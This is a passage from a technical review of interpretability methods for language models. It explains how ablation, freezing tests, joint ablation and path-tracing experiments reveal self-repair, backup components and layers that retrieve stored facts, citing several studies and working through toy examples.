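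A full ablation tests only one altered signal strength, so the researchers varied the strength in steps. They asked four models of between seven and nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

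For each pair, let a be the core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With m the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the paired true and false statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −1, which replaces the signal for "true" with the one for "false". If the activations are 5 and 3, setting it to zero is a dose of −4, far below both natural values. Zeroing a neuron can therefore disturb the signal by very different amounts, even though the code is the same.

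The researchers then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. A unit here is a single neuron or a single direction in a layer's output. They defined its contribution E as the margin lost when its value is replaced by the one from the partner prompt at the corresponding dose. Between −1 and +1, they describe the result with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, *own*, is the unit's contribution to the answer when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. We call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution becomes more positive or less negative as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on part of the core's signal.

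One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so its estimated contribution is −2.95 in the intact model and −1.79 when the core is neutral. An ablation study that compared only those two states would count the increase of 1.16 as repair, even though the neuron works against the right answer in both.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. These 68 follow the law only in that sense, because the test did not check whether a straight line was the best description. When the researchers predicted responses at two intermediate doses from lines fitted to the other three, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A quadratic curve fitted those points better. The response is smooth and nearly linear within the natural range but levels off beyond it.

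They also tested the ten later heads of GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, including the backup heads that earlier researchers found. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers oppose one another in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the one from the layer before. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Intervening on the previous layer's output also changed the strength of the correction.

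This finding only partly supports Ahmad and colleagues. It concerns whole output vectors, so it does not show that layers specifically oppose the right answer. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2, a family in which other researchers have found repair. Because the correction comes mostly from the very next layer, ablating a band of eight layers would also remove most of the correction.

### Why 30% and 4.5% measure different things

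Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain their results, and concluded that it accounts for at most 4.5%. This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30% are fractions of different quantities, so they need not conflict.

Rushing and Nanda asked how much rescaling boosts the whole logit, as a share of the removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a single later unit's contribution could be due to rescaling. The same run can give a large figure for the first measure and a small one for the second. Suppose that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5. Rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit, or 40% of the head's direct effect. If a later neuron's contribution changes from −1.0 to −0.5 in the same run, rescaling alone would have moved it to −1.02, a change of only 0.02 in the opposite direction.

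The interventions also differ. Deleting a component's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while swapping in the value from an opposite statement can lengthen it. The 30% is an average over many heads, whereas the 4.5% is the largest share among three selected neurons in three models. The 4.5% also occurred at a dose far outside the natural range, and the largest share within that range was 0.6%.

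Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to deletions, for which they recommend holding the scaling factor fixed. A researcher who zeroes a band of layers should therefore not rely on the 4.5% figure to dismiss rescaling.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

A later component may start compensating only once the middle layers are ablated, or it may already have been opposing their output in proportion to its strength, so that ablation only reduced what it was responding to. Weakening that output in steps would help distinguish these explanations. If the component was already opposing the output, its contribution should change from the first step. If it switches on only when the signal fails, its contribution should stay flat until the signal is weak and then rise sharply.

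Ahmad and colleagues found smooth responses, which count against a sharp switch in the units they tested. They chose those units because the units' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they tested one task at one token position. Their results don't rule out a dormant backup. They acknowledge that a component with almost no coupling to the intact signal could still become active after an ablation.

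A component's contribution in the intact model is by itself a poor guide to whether it is a dormant backup or a proportional counterweight. If its contribution is 1 minus the band's signal, and that signal is 1 in the intact model, it contributes nothing there and 1 when the signal is neutral, just as a dormant backup would. Strengthening the band's output slightly would be more informative, because a proportional counterweight should start to oppose the answer, while a backup that activates only when the band fails should remain inactive. Rushing and Nanda ran a related test in GPT-2 Medium by adding a head's output back into its own input. The head's contribution fell in proportion to the amount they added.

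If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's results arose because the replacements happened to deliver different doses. Repeating the single-head ablations on paired prompts and plotting repair against dose should then bring the points much closer to a line. If the scatter stays just as wide, a fixed coupling is not enough to explain it.

A claim about redundancy depends more on the intercept than on the slope. A positive intercept means the later unit supports the right answer even when the signal from the ablated component is neutral, so it must be getting information from elsewhere. If the intercept is zero or negative, the unit only stops opposing the answer, as in model B.

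### The freezing test

The researcher can measure compensation by running the same ablation with the later layers free and then frozen.

1. Run the intact model on each prompt. Record the last-token output of every attention and MLP layer after the band, the final scaling factor S, and each layer's contribution to the margin.
2. Ablate the band and let the later layers respond. The change in margin is the total effect. Record the contributions again to see which layers changed.
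3. Ablate the band again, but overwrite the later outputs and S with the values from step 1. The change in margin is now the direct effect.
4. Repeat step 3 but let S change. The difference from step 3 is the effect of final rescaling alone.

In both invented models above, the loss is 0.3 in step 2 and 3.0 in step 3. The records from steps 1 and 2 distinguish the models, because the later layers' contribution rises from 0 to +2.7 in model A and from −2.7 to 0 in model B.

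*Successor Heads* (2023) gives a shortcut for step 3. At the end of an intact run, the researcher subtracts the component's output from the final vector and adds the replacement. If S stays fixed, this should give the same result as freezing every later layer, so a mismatch points to a mistake in the code. When an ablation removes only the band's attention, the outputs of the MLPs inside the band can also change, so the researcher has to freeze them too.

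The two losses are best compared prompt by prompt because repair varies so much. For a summary, dividing the average compensation by the average direct loss is safer than averaging the individual ratios, which become very large when the direct loss is close to zero.

If both losses are small, the band made little direct contribution for later layers to offset. It may still have contributed indirectly, and the full freeze cannot detect this in two common situations.

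The first is an ablation at an earlier token. McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the last token can have a direct effect on its prediction, because information at other tokens has to pass through attention first. If the researcher removes the MLPs that enrich "The Space Needle" at the subject's last token and freezes everything afterwards, the margin doesn't change at all. A more useful test would freeze only the later layers at that token. If the margin then falls further than it did with those layers free, they had been making up for the missing enrichment.

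In the second situation, the band guides a later layer instead of writing the answer itself. In Zeng and colleagues' dictionary experiment, the ablated layers guided layer 19's attention, and layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer without that guidance. Freezing every later layer would restore layer 19's intact output and hide the damage. The researcher should instead leave layer 19 free and hold layers 23 and 27 at their intact outputs. Any drop in the margin below the 11.6 left by the original ablation would measure how much extra those two layers had supplied. Any support they give the answer in the intact model would remain in place.

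A partial freeze is harder to interpret than a full one because the layers left free receive a mix of intact and altered outputs that the model never produces by itself, and the mismatch may change their outputs. In a full freeze, only the final normalisation and the output matrix act on the combined vector, and holding S fixed removes most of that concern.

### What a positive result establishes

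A large direct loss with a small total loss shows that the band's output favoured the right answer and that something later offset its removal. The null result therefore does not mean that the band contributes nothing. However, this pattern does not show that the layers that offset the loss perform retrieval in the intact model. Late MLPs can offset a loss by suppressing the answer less, as they did at layer 23 of Chinchilla 7B. An attention layer that contributes more may be retrieving the answer only because the band is missing, or it may be copying an answer that earlier layers had already found.

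The later layers might also be reacting to the size of the disturbance rather than to the loss of the answer. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing sets of three unrelated heads, matched to the main heads in damage caused, shift in the output and depth. After these removals, their score ranked known backups above other heads only about 40% of the time, compared with about 94% when they removed the main heads, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, using replacements that match an ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed.

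The same control would work for a band of layers. The researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the change the ablation makes to the band's output, then records the later layers' contributions. If those contributions rise as much as they did after the real ablation, the later layers' response is not specific to the missing answer.

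## Testing for parallel routes by removing components together

The freezing test measures how later layers respond to the loss of a band, so it can miss a second route that was already active in the intact model or that begins before the band. Joint ablation tests for such a route by disabling it in the same run as the band. If each route can compensate for the loss of the other, removing both should reduce performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone.

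### The interaction term

Let L(A) be the margin lost when the researcher removes band A alone, L(B) the loss from removing band B alone, and L(A, B) the loss from removing both in one run. The interaction term is

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

In the toy model with a margin of 6, different mechanisms give these values:

| Mechanism | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
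| Two sufficient routes, one in each band | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Main route in A, dormant backup in B that restores 70% | 1.8 | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Additive, with 2 from each band | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Chain that runs through both bands | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| A not used, whole mechanism in B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A positive interaction term means that the bands at least partly compensate for each other. The extra run also distinguishes the incomplete backup from the additive mechanism. Removing one band causes a loss of 1.8 for the incomplete backup and 2 for the additive mechanism, but their interaction terms are 4.2 and 0.

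The loss from removing both components does not by itself show that there are two sufficient routes, because the mechanism could lie entirely in B. Only the loss from removing B alone distinguishes these cases. The same reasoning underlies Halpern's minimality condition.

The researcher also needs a measure on which separate contributions add up. Suppose bands A and B each contribute 4 to the margin and the rest of the model subtracts 2. Removing either band leaves a margin of 2 and a right answer, while removing both leaves −2 and a wrong answer. The bands look like two sufficient routes if the researcher measures accuracy, but the interaction term on the margin is zero.

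### Primary and backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small on a name-completion task called indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers found three attention heads, the primary name movers, that write the correct name to the output. They also found eight backup name movers, which write it more strongly when the primary heads are removed.

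In Gong and colleagues' figures, the intact model gives "Mary" an average margin of 2.57 over "John". Removing the three primary heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight backup heads reduces it by 1.30. The reductions from removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to 0.67. The joint reduction is about 1.9 times that sum, and the difference between them, the interaction term, is 0.63.

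Removing all eleven heads leaves a margin of 1.27, about half the original. Other components must supply this remainder, either because they always did or because they too respond to the removal. Since the average margin is still positive, a researcher who counted only right answers might have concluded that even the eleven heads together hardly mattered.

Gong and colleagues also found that removing the primary heads raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68. They then repeated the removal while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which cancels that rise of 1.11. The margin fell by 0.57 more than with the removal alone, so the backups compensate for part of the loss. This extra fall is only about half of the cancelled rise, which suggests that something else, such as a later layer or the final normalisation, made up the rest.

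### Conditional co-ablation

In GPT-2 small, the researchers already knew which heads to remove together. Usually, researchers know only which part they ablated and have to search for whatever replaced it. Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation for this search. It starts from a known primary set S and scores every other component u.

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
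2. Remove u alone and record how much each logit changes.
3. Restore u, remove the whole of S, and record the new logits as a second baseline.
4. Remove u as well as S, and record how much each logit changes from the second baseline.
5. Turn both sets of changes into single numbers and subtract the first from the second.

For step 5, if v(t) is the change in the logit of token t and p(t) is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

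E(v) = Σ p(t) (v(t) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by p. This is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary. It ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, since softmax does too, and it gives most weight to tokens the model considered likely. Averaged over prompts, the score is

score(u) = E(change from removing u when S is gone) − E(change from removing u when S is present)

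A backup gets a high score because removing it has a much larger effect once S is gone. A component whose removal has the same effect whether or not S is present scores zero, even if that effect is large.

The subtraction also saves the researcher from testing every combination. With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with each head, each pair and all three together, giving seven interaction terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the difference between the logit changes in steps 4 and 2 equals the sum of all seven. The sum doesn't give the separate terms, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

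#### Why the intact model is not enough

In the intact model, a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. A possible backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b] w

where z₀ is everything else in the model and w is the push towards the right answer. The component n appears nowhere in the formula.

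When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 regardless of b. Removing b or slightly changing its activation has no effect, so b looks the same as n. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies all of w.

The proof covers only scores computed separately for each component, not measurements that relate one component to another. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the primary heads in the intact model, known backups ranked above other heads 93% of the time. Researchers who already know the primary heads can therefore find good hints about backups in intact runs.

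#### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backup heads among GPT-2 small's 141 other heads. They report the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking method | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
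| Size of each head's effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing the wrong three heads | 0.40 |

The last row shows the matched control that ruled out a response to general damage. It is the average of the 16 best matches among 5,000 random sets of three heads.

The ranking is less precise at the top than 0.941 suggests, because only four of the eight known backups are among its first eight heads. Gong and colleagues also removed the ranking's first eight heads together with the primary heads, and compared the result with removing the primary heads and the known backups. The output probabilities were fairly close, with a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads. But the margins differed by 0.99, compared with 1.24 for random heads. They call this a close match, but 0.99 is more than a third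 of the intact margin.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests of four kinds of attention head, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to the repair, although the correlation was positive in eleven of the tests. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the method found heads for in-context copying that filled in the missing response better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next-strongest copying heads, which are a stricter control.

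To apply the method to a null result, the researcher makes the ablated band the primary set. For layers 12 to 19 of a 32-layer model, the candidates could be the attention and MLP outputs of the other 24 layers. Those 48 candidates require 97 runs per prompt, plus the intact run. If the model doesn't use the band, removing it should leave every candidate's effect roughly unchanged, so all the scores should be near zero. If another layer compensates for the band's removal, that layer should score well above zero.

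When a component gets a high score, either it or the band could be the backup. If the band is the dormant backup, removing it makes the loss of the main route more damaging, so the main route gets the high score. Restoring each separately in a corrupted run, or comparing their direct contributions in the intact model, would help show which is the backup.

### Neurons that vote for the same word

Joint ablation can also start from a group of components that tend to work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups among the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which neurons influenced each prediction on ten million prompts, linked neurons that influenced the same predictions unusually often, and split the resulting graph into groups.

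One group has six neurons in six layers between 2 and 14, and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". To study how these neurons jointly produce this effect, the researchers disabled all other MLP neurons in those six layers except four that are influential on most kinds of text. They then removed every subset of the six on 100 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

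| Neurons kept from the group | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All but the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Six single removals would each have looked like a null result, but the group is essential to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

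The figures could come from neurons whose contributions simply add up, with none contributing more when another is missing. Suppose that after "an", words beginning with a vowel lead all others by 10 logits, and each neuron adds 2.4 to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 7.6 and a divergence below 0.001. Removing all six turns the lead into a deficit of 4.4 and produces a divergence of about 4.4. The divergence barely rises over the first few removals because the model starts out giving words that begin with a vowel nearly all the probability. Measuring the lead after removing each subset would show whether the real neurons behave this way.

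A second group of neurons in the same model copies names from earlier in the prompt, which is closer to in-context retrieval. With most other neurons in the relevant layers already disabled, removing just one of the group's neurons, in layer 23, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is a single point of failure under these conditions, but the intact model may be less affected by its loss.

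### A community of copying heads

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) grouped attention heads without running the model on any text. A head's weights determine which directions in the residual stream it reads from and which it writes to. For each pair of heads, Wang calculated how strongly the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. Grouping the heads in GPT-2 small by their strongest links produced five communities, one of which had 30 heads, including all five of the model's known induction heads.

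Wang tested this community on in-context copying. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so the model could predict the second block only by copying from the first. The measure was how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Wang then replaced the heads' outputs with averages:

- Removing all 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of that improvement.
- Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%.
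- Removing 30 random heads, spread over the layers in the same way, destroyed a median of 1.9%.

Something other than the five induction heads must be able to support copying, since 39% of the improvement remains without them. Wang describes the other 25 heads as almost inert individually and concludes that they carry redundant machinery.

That conclusion also requires measuring the loss from removing the 25 heads together while leaving the induction heads in place. If that loss were about 34%, it would account for the gap between 60.8% and 94.7%, and the effects of the two groups would simply add up. A loss near zero would mean that the 25 heads matter only when the induction heads are missing. Removing heads one at a time can't measure this loss, because heads with little individual effect can have a large combined effect.

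### Components that look redundant without any repair

Even in a purely additive model, replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt may flip the model's answer, while removing the component may leave the answer unchanged. A researcher could easily take these results as a sign of redundancy, with other components compensating for the one removed.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that a swap changes the decision score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while a removal changes it by the size of the component's contribution on one prompt. The size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

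Suppose a positive score means "yes" and a negative score means "no". One prompt scores +1 and a matched prompt scores −1. Two components each contribute +0.6 on the first prompt and −0.6 on the second, and the rest of the model contributes −0.2 on the first and +0.2 on the second.

| Intervention on the first prompt | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Yes |
| Swap in either component's output from the second prompt | −0.2 | No |
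| Remove either component | 0.4 | Yes |
| Remove both components | −0.2 | No |

Removing either component alone causes a drop of 0.6, and removing both causes a drop of 1.2, so the interaction term is zero and neither component compensates for the other. If we looked only at the answers, each component would appear to control the decision and yet to have a substitute.

The paper also describes how a joint ablation can make a model fail on exactly half of the prompts. If the removed components held everything that distinguished two matched prompts, and their contributions to the two were equal and opposite, both prompts get the average of their original scores. With scores of +3 and −1, both become +1, so the model answers "yes" to both. An accuracy of 50% then means the model is giving one fixed answer rather than guessing. Splitting the results by correct answer would show this. In small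 transformers trained on an artificial task, only about one matched pair in ten met the paper's conditions for predicting this collapse, but about four times as many pairs collapsed.

### When the search finds no backup

If a researcher removes the main mechanism and finds nothing in the remaining components that can replace it, that is a second null result, and it needs the same checks as the first.

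Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran such a search on a task that involves word meaning more than retrieval. A model should prefer a person, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", and something inanimate, such as "storm", after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers looked for the connections between components that carry this difference in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

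They measured faithfulness, the share of the difference between the two kinds of prompt that a set of connections can restore. In each model, they chose a set that reached at least 85%. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections cut faithfulness to between 1.4% and 5.6%. When they instead removed sets of 20 from the next 180 ranks, faithfulness never fell below 58%.

They then removed the chosen set and repeated the whole search on the remaining connections. The best result in any model was 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 before searching again, the best results ranged from 0.016 to 0.056. They concluded that there was no strong, compact backup, but noted that one might appear under a different measure of success, on different data, or as a much larger set of connections than the search favours.

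A backup that fully replaced the 20 removed connections would have preserved the preference, so the loss had already ruled one out under this intervention. The second search adds evidence against a partial backup. But two parallel routes can share an early step, and removing that step disables both. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-ranked, so removing the top connections probably cut off later components that could otherwise have served as a backup. In Llama, the full set contained more than 42,000 individual connections, so removing it could have removed a backup as well.

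A failed search is more convincing if the same method succeeds where a backup is known to exist. GPT-2 small allows such a test because its name-mover heads have eight known backups. Gong and colleagues found that the best score computed from the intact model ranked none of them in its top eight, so a researcher who examined only those eight heads would have wrongly reported that there were no backups. Punzo and colleagues recomputed their ranking after the removal, which should work better, but did not report testing it on a known backup.

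### Redundancy that depends on the prompt

A second route may work for one prompt and fail for a nearly identical one, as in an informal experiment on a single pair of prompts in the 24-layer model Qwen1.5-1.8B. The first prompt lists Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango, then counts off Peach, Orange and Grape, leaving "Mango" as the answer. The second has the same list but counts off Peach, Mango and Grape, leaving "Orange".

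Removing all attention in layer 12 left the margin at 92.6% of its original 9.35 on the first prompt, but reduced it from 10.72 to almost nothing on the second. The experimenter took this to mean that the model normally has several routes, and that changing the input disabled all but one.

The order of the words suggests a more specific explanation. In the first prompt, the model could find the answer by copying the list in order, because Mango follows Grape. In the second, copying would also give "Mango", which is now wrong, so the model has to work out which fruit is missing. Layer 12 may be needed for that step and not for copying. If so, the two routes perform different tasks that give the same answer on the first prompt. One pair of prompts can't establish this, but testing lists in other orders would be easy.

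The same approach can separate stored-fact retrieval from in-context retrieval. If a prompt contains the statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle, followed by a question about its location, the model can get "Seattle" from either its weights or the prompt. Removing a band of layers used to read the prompt might therefore have no effect. Changing "Seattle" to "Rome" in the statement makes the two sources disagree. If the model then answers "Rome" when intact and "Seattle" without the band, it was using the band to read the prompt, and the stored fact had compensated for the band's removal in the original test.

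### A band-level null that moved up the layers

*Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, a short, informal forum post, reports a null result for a band of layers. Its author gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers where the second was twice the first plus three, and the model continued the pattern. To find the layer at which the model had worked out the rule, the author copied the residual stream from this run into a run without the examples. The rule first carried over at layer 12.

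Removing every attention head in layers 10 and 11 did not significantly change the answer. The first layer at which copying the residual stream worked moved from 12 to 14, and heads in layer 13 became very active. Removing layer 13's heads moved it again, to layer 16, with strong activity in layer 15. The model still answered correctly without layer 15's heads, but copying now transferred something close to the finished answer instead of the rule.

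The shift in the threshold is more informative than the unchanged answer because it suggests that the ablation removed something the model had been using. Later heads then did similar work. They may have been dormant backups, or they may read the examples in every run, with an effect that is visible only when earlier heads don't supply the rule first. The post doesn't report effect sizes, control ablations or results on other tasks, so its account is more a hypothesis than reliable evidence.

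The removals also never made the model fail, so there is no joint loss to compare with the separate ones. A stronger test would remove attention from layers 10 to 15 together, then from layers 10 and 11 alone and from layers 12 to 15 alone, and record the margin each time.

### Choosing which sets to remove

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 3.8 trillion sets of eight. Bands of layers are more manageable, since a 32-layer model can be divided into eight four-layer bands, which form 28 pairs.

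Testing pairs is not always enough. If three routes can each produce the answer, removing any two leaves performance unchanged, so every pairwise interaction term is zero. Conditional co-ablation also misses this redundancy when the primary set contains only one of the three, because the third route still produces the answer after the candidate is removed. This could matter in larger models, where *The Kinetics of Training* reports abilities that survived until three heads were removed.

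One solution is to add the highest-scoring candidate to the primary set and repeat the search until the model no longer gives the correct answer. If no candidate stands out, the researcher can remove one whose earlier removal had no apparent effect and continue. The researcher then restores the removed components one at a time. A component that brings the answer back by itself supplies a route, given the components still intact, while one that changes nothing may have been irrelevant.

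Removing more components makes the model more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to retrieval. Each missing layer moves the input to the remaining layers further from what they received in training, and two such changes together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction term between two bands can therefore be positive even if they share no function.

To rule this out, the researcher needs interaction terms for random sets as well as their total losses. Suppose that removing layers 12 to 15 causes a loss of 0.3, removing layers 20 to 23 causes a loss of 0.4, and removing both causes a loss of 4.0. The interaction term is 3.3. Whether this is strong evidence that the two bands compensate for each other depends on the terms for other pairs of four-layer bands at similar depths. If those are about 3, removing eight layers does disproportionately more damage than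 removing four, whichever bands are chosen. If they are about 0.5, the result is specific to this pair.

The random sets should match the chosen set in size, component type and depth, and preferably in the damage they do. They can also show that a model is unsuitable for the test. Wang found that deleting two well-chosen directions from the residual stream destroyed 82 to 96% of in-context copying in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In GPT-Neo-125M, random deletions destroyed 60 to 98%, so Wang excluded that model from the comparison.

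## Showing directly that retrieval is spread over layers

Joint ablation can show that two bands compensate for each other, but it works by damaging the model. To claim that retrieval is spread over layers, a researcher also needs positive evidence that several components each contribute to the answer on the same prompt, that together they are enough to produce it, and that the pattern holds on other prompts.

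The condition "on the same prompt" prevents the common mistake of inferring from averages over facts that the retrieval of each fact is spread over layers. Twelve layers could each retrieve a different one of twelve facts, adding 6 to the margin for that fact and nothing for the others. Every layer would then contribute 0.5 on average, as in the toy model's additive mechanism, even though each fact depends on a single layer.

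Decoding the answer at many layers is not enough to show that retrieval is spread over them either. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, fitted linear decoders to the last token's vector in Llama models, using prompts about chemical elements. The decoders recovered an element's group in the periodic table from the middle layers even when the prompt asked for its atomic number. But the residual stream carries a retrieved fact onwards, so a decoder could succeed at thirty layers even if only one of them retrieved it.

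Tests of whether a set of components is enough to perform a task can also mislead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways to test a circuit, a set of connections between components that can do the task. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Keeping the extra connections let information travel along paths that the search for the circuit had rejected.

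### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues make the most direct case that retrieval of stored facts is spread over layers. They looked for the layers that must process the subject of a prompt before the model can give the right answer. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

They used two operations on the vectors at the subject's tokens. Locking at a layer copies the subject's vectors from that layer into every later one, so no later layer can change them. Isolating a path lets only chosen layers process the subject. For the path [4, 8], the starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" go straight into layer 4, and layer 4's output goes straight into layer 8. At the skipped layers, the researchers insert vectors from a run on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Any later token that attends to the subject at a skipped layer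 receives information about Gates, which favours the answer "English".

The search for a path has four steps:

1. Lock the subject at each layer in turn and find the earliest one at which the model still answers "German". For Merkel this is layer 9, which becomes the upper limit of the path.
2. Send the starting vectors directly into the highest layer that still gives "German". Jumping to layer 5 gives "English", so the search settles on layer 4.
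3. From layer 4, make the longest jump that works, which leads to layer 8.
4. Continue until locking the subject after the latest layer preserves the answer, or until the path reaches the upper limit.

The search is greedy because it takes the longest jump available at each step and never goes back to change an earlier one. To find an alternative path, the researchers repeated the search without the upper limit from step 1. They also built hybrid paths by joining the start of the original, or primary, path to the end of the alternative.

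They applied the method to 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model had answered correctly. Path lengths count the starting vectors as one step.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Earliest layer at which locking preserves the answer, on average | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
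| Cases with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

Hochman and colleagues conclude that several layers, often not adjacent, take part in retrieving each fact, and that models have more than one path to the same fact. The evidence is stronger for the first claim.

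### Locking is also an ablation

Locking the subject tokens at layer 4 of LLaMA 3.1 8B removes everything that layers 5 to 31 would have written there (the paper numbers layers from 0). If the model still answers "German", the researcher has a null result covering 27 of the 32 layers. The simplest explanation is that the model had already finished the necessary work at the subject, so the result does not suggest that those 27 layers hold spare copies of the fact.

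Disabling only layers 12 to 19 at the subject's tokens in this model should also usually leave the answer unchanged, whether the earlier retrieval was localised or distributed. There are exceptions, because for some facts locking preserved the answer only from layer 15 or even layer 20.

The locking test checks only whether the model's top answer stays the same. The average point at which LLaMA has enough information to answer correctly is 4.61, but later layers may still enrich the subject and raise the margin. Repeating the test while measuring the margin would show how much those layers add.

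Information can also leave the subject before the path ends. Hochman and colleagues took the subject's vectors from the end of the primary path and inserted them into all later layers, while giving the earlier layers vectors from the other subject. The models still gave the right answer in only 55.5% of cases for LLaMA and 44% for Qwen. In a separate test, 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's needed at least one layer to pass correct information about the subject to later tokens.

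For about 15% of paths, this transfer had to begin at layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the model should not yet have retrieved the attribute. The transfer may instead carry the name to later tokens, where the model then retrieves the fact. Part of the retrieval would then happen outside the path that the method traces.

### How spread out the primary paths are

"Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's primary paths better than LLaMA's, two-thirds of which skip no layers. The average LLaMA path ends at layer 4.61 and uses 4.9 of the about 5.6 layers available to it, counting layer 0. The average Qwen path uses 7.0 of 9.0. The typical LLaMA path is therefore close to an unbroken run of the first few layers.

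That is still evidence against retrieval by a single layer if every layer on the path helps retrieve the fact. But some layers may only prepare the subject for later processing. The model has to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person, and layer 5 may fail on the starting vectors because it never received such inputs in training. Hochman and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a layer on the path may extract the attribute, make it easier to extract, or convert it into a usable form. Their claim that the parameters of several layers store the fact is stronger than that definition supports.

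In one relevant test, they inserted the subject's vectors from each layer on the path into a different prompt, designed to make the model write the subject's name. This recovered the full name somewhere along the path for only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. They infer that retrieval does not require a separate stage at which the model identifies the subject. However, this is another null result, and the model may represent the person in a form the test cannot detect.

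A better control would repeat the path search with a question that needs little stored knowledge, such as whether "Angela Merkel" is the name of a person or a city. If the path were just as long, most of its layers would probably be preparing the name. The paper's comparison of attributes doesn't settle this because the results are inconsistent. Broad attributes, such as a continent, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters, but the order varied between models and between primary and alternative paths.

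### Whether the model uses the alternative paths

If the model produces the answer when researchers force the subject through an alternative path, then a different set of layers can retrieve it. This is evidence that those layers are sufficient, which a null result from ablation cannot provide. But the two paths don't have to be completely separate, so they may share essential layers.

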